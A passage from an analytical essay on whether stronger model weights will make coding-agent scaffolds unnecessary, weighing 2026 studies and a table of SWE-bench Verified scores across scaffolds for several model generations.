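This evidence could mean that the weights are taking over what scaffolds used to do, and that most scaffolds will eventually be unnecessary. It could instead mean that scaffolds remain important, and that developers or models will keep adjusting them to each new set of weights.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) has evidence for both answers. While a coding model with 9 billion weights trained, one helper model wrote short guides for tasks where the coding model's approach was flawed, and another revised its tools and the code that runs automatically around them. The resulting agent scored 9.8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than one trained by standard reinforcement learning with a fixed scaffold. The benefit of the guides lasted after the researchers removed them, so training had moved that advice into the weights. The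 tools stayed outside the weights, and they worked better when they were revised as the model changed than when they were kept in their early versions.

To show that newer models need less scaffolding, researchers would have to run several generations of models in the same simple and elaborate scaffolds and find that the gap shrinks. A rising score in a simple scaffold isn't enough, because the score in the elaborate one may be rising just as fast. The published gains in *LEGO-RL* (2026) allow a small test of this kind. They cover two generations of a Qwen model, and a version of the older one that had further reinforcement learning inside coding scaffolds, all on SWE-bench Verified:

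| Model | Worst of three scaffolds | Best of three scaffolds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 6.8 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.6% | 67.4% | 6.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with the extra training | 66.6% | 70.4% | 3.8 points |

The newer generation scored higher everywhere, but its scores depended on the scaffold just as much. Training inside scaffolds nearly halved the gap. A change of 3 points is weak evidence at best, because there were only three scaffolds and scores normally vary between runs.

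More capable models don't reliably depend less on their scaffolds either. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, four scaffolds have scores for both Opus 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5. The gap between the best and worst of these scaffolds is 18.4 points for Opus and 10.1 for Haiku. By contrast, the two strongest models Dan and colleagues tested did about as well with a single command-line tool as with fuller sets of tools, though their scores left little room for improvement.

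Zhang and colleagues reject the idea that better models will outgrow their scaffolds. They cite an automated search that raised GPT-5.4 from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, and they note that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved but did not remove them. They also argue that a better model can't make up for missing feedback. This must be true in the simplest cases, since a model can't respond to a failed test if the scaffold never puts the result in its context. But the argument only justifies a simple scaffold, since mini-swe-agent already returns the result of every command in a hundred lines of code.
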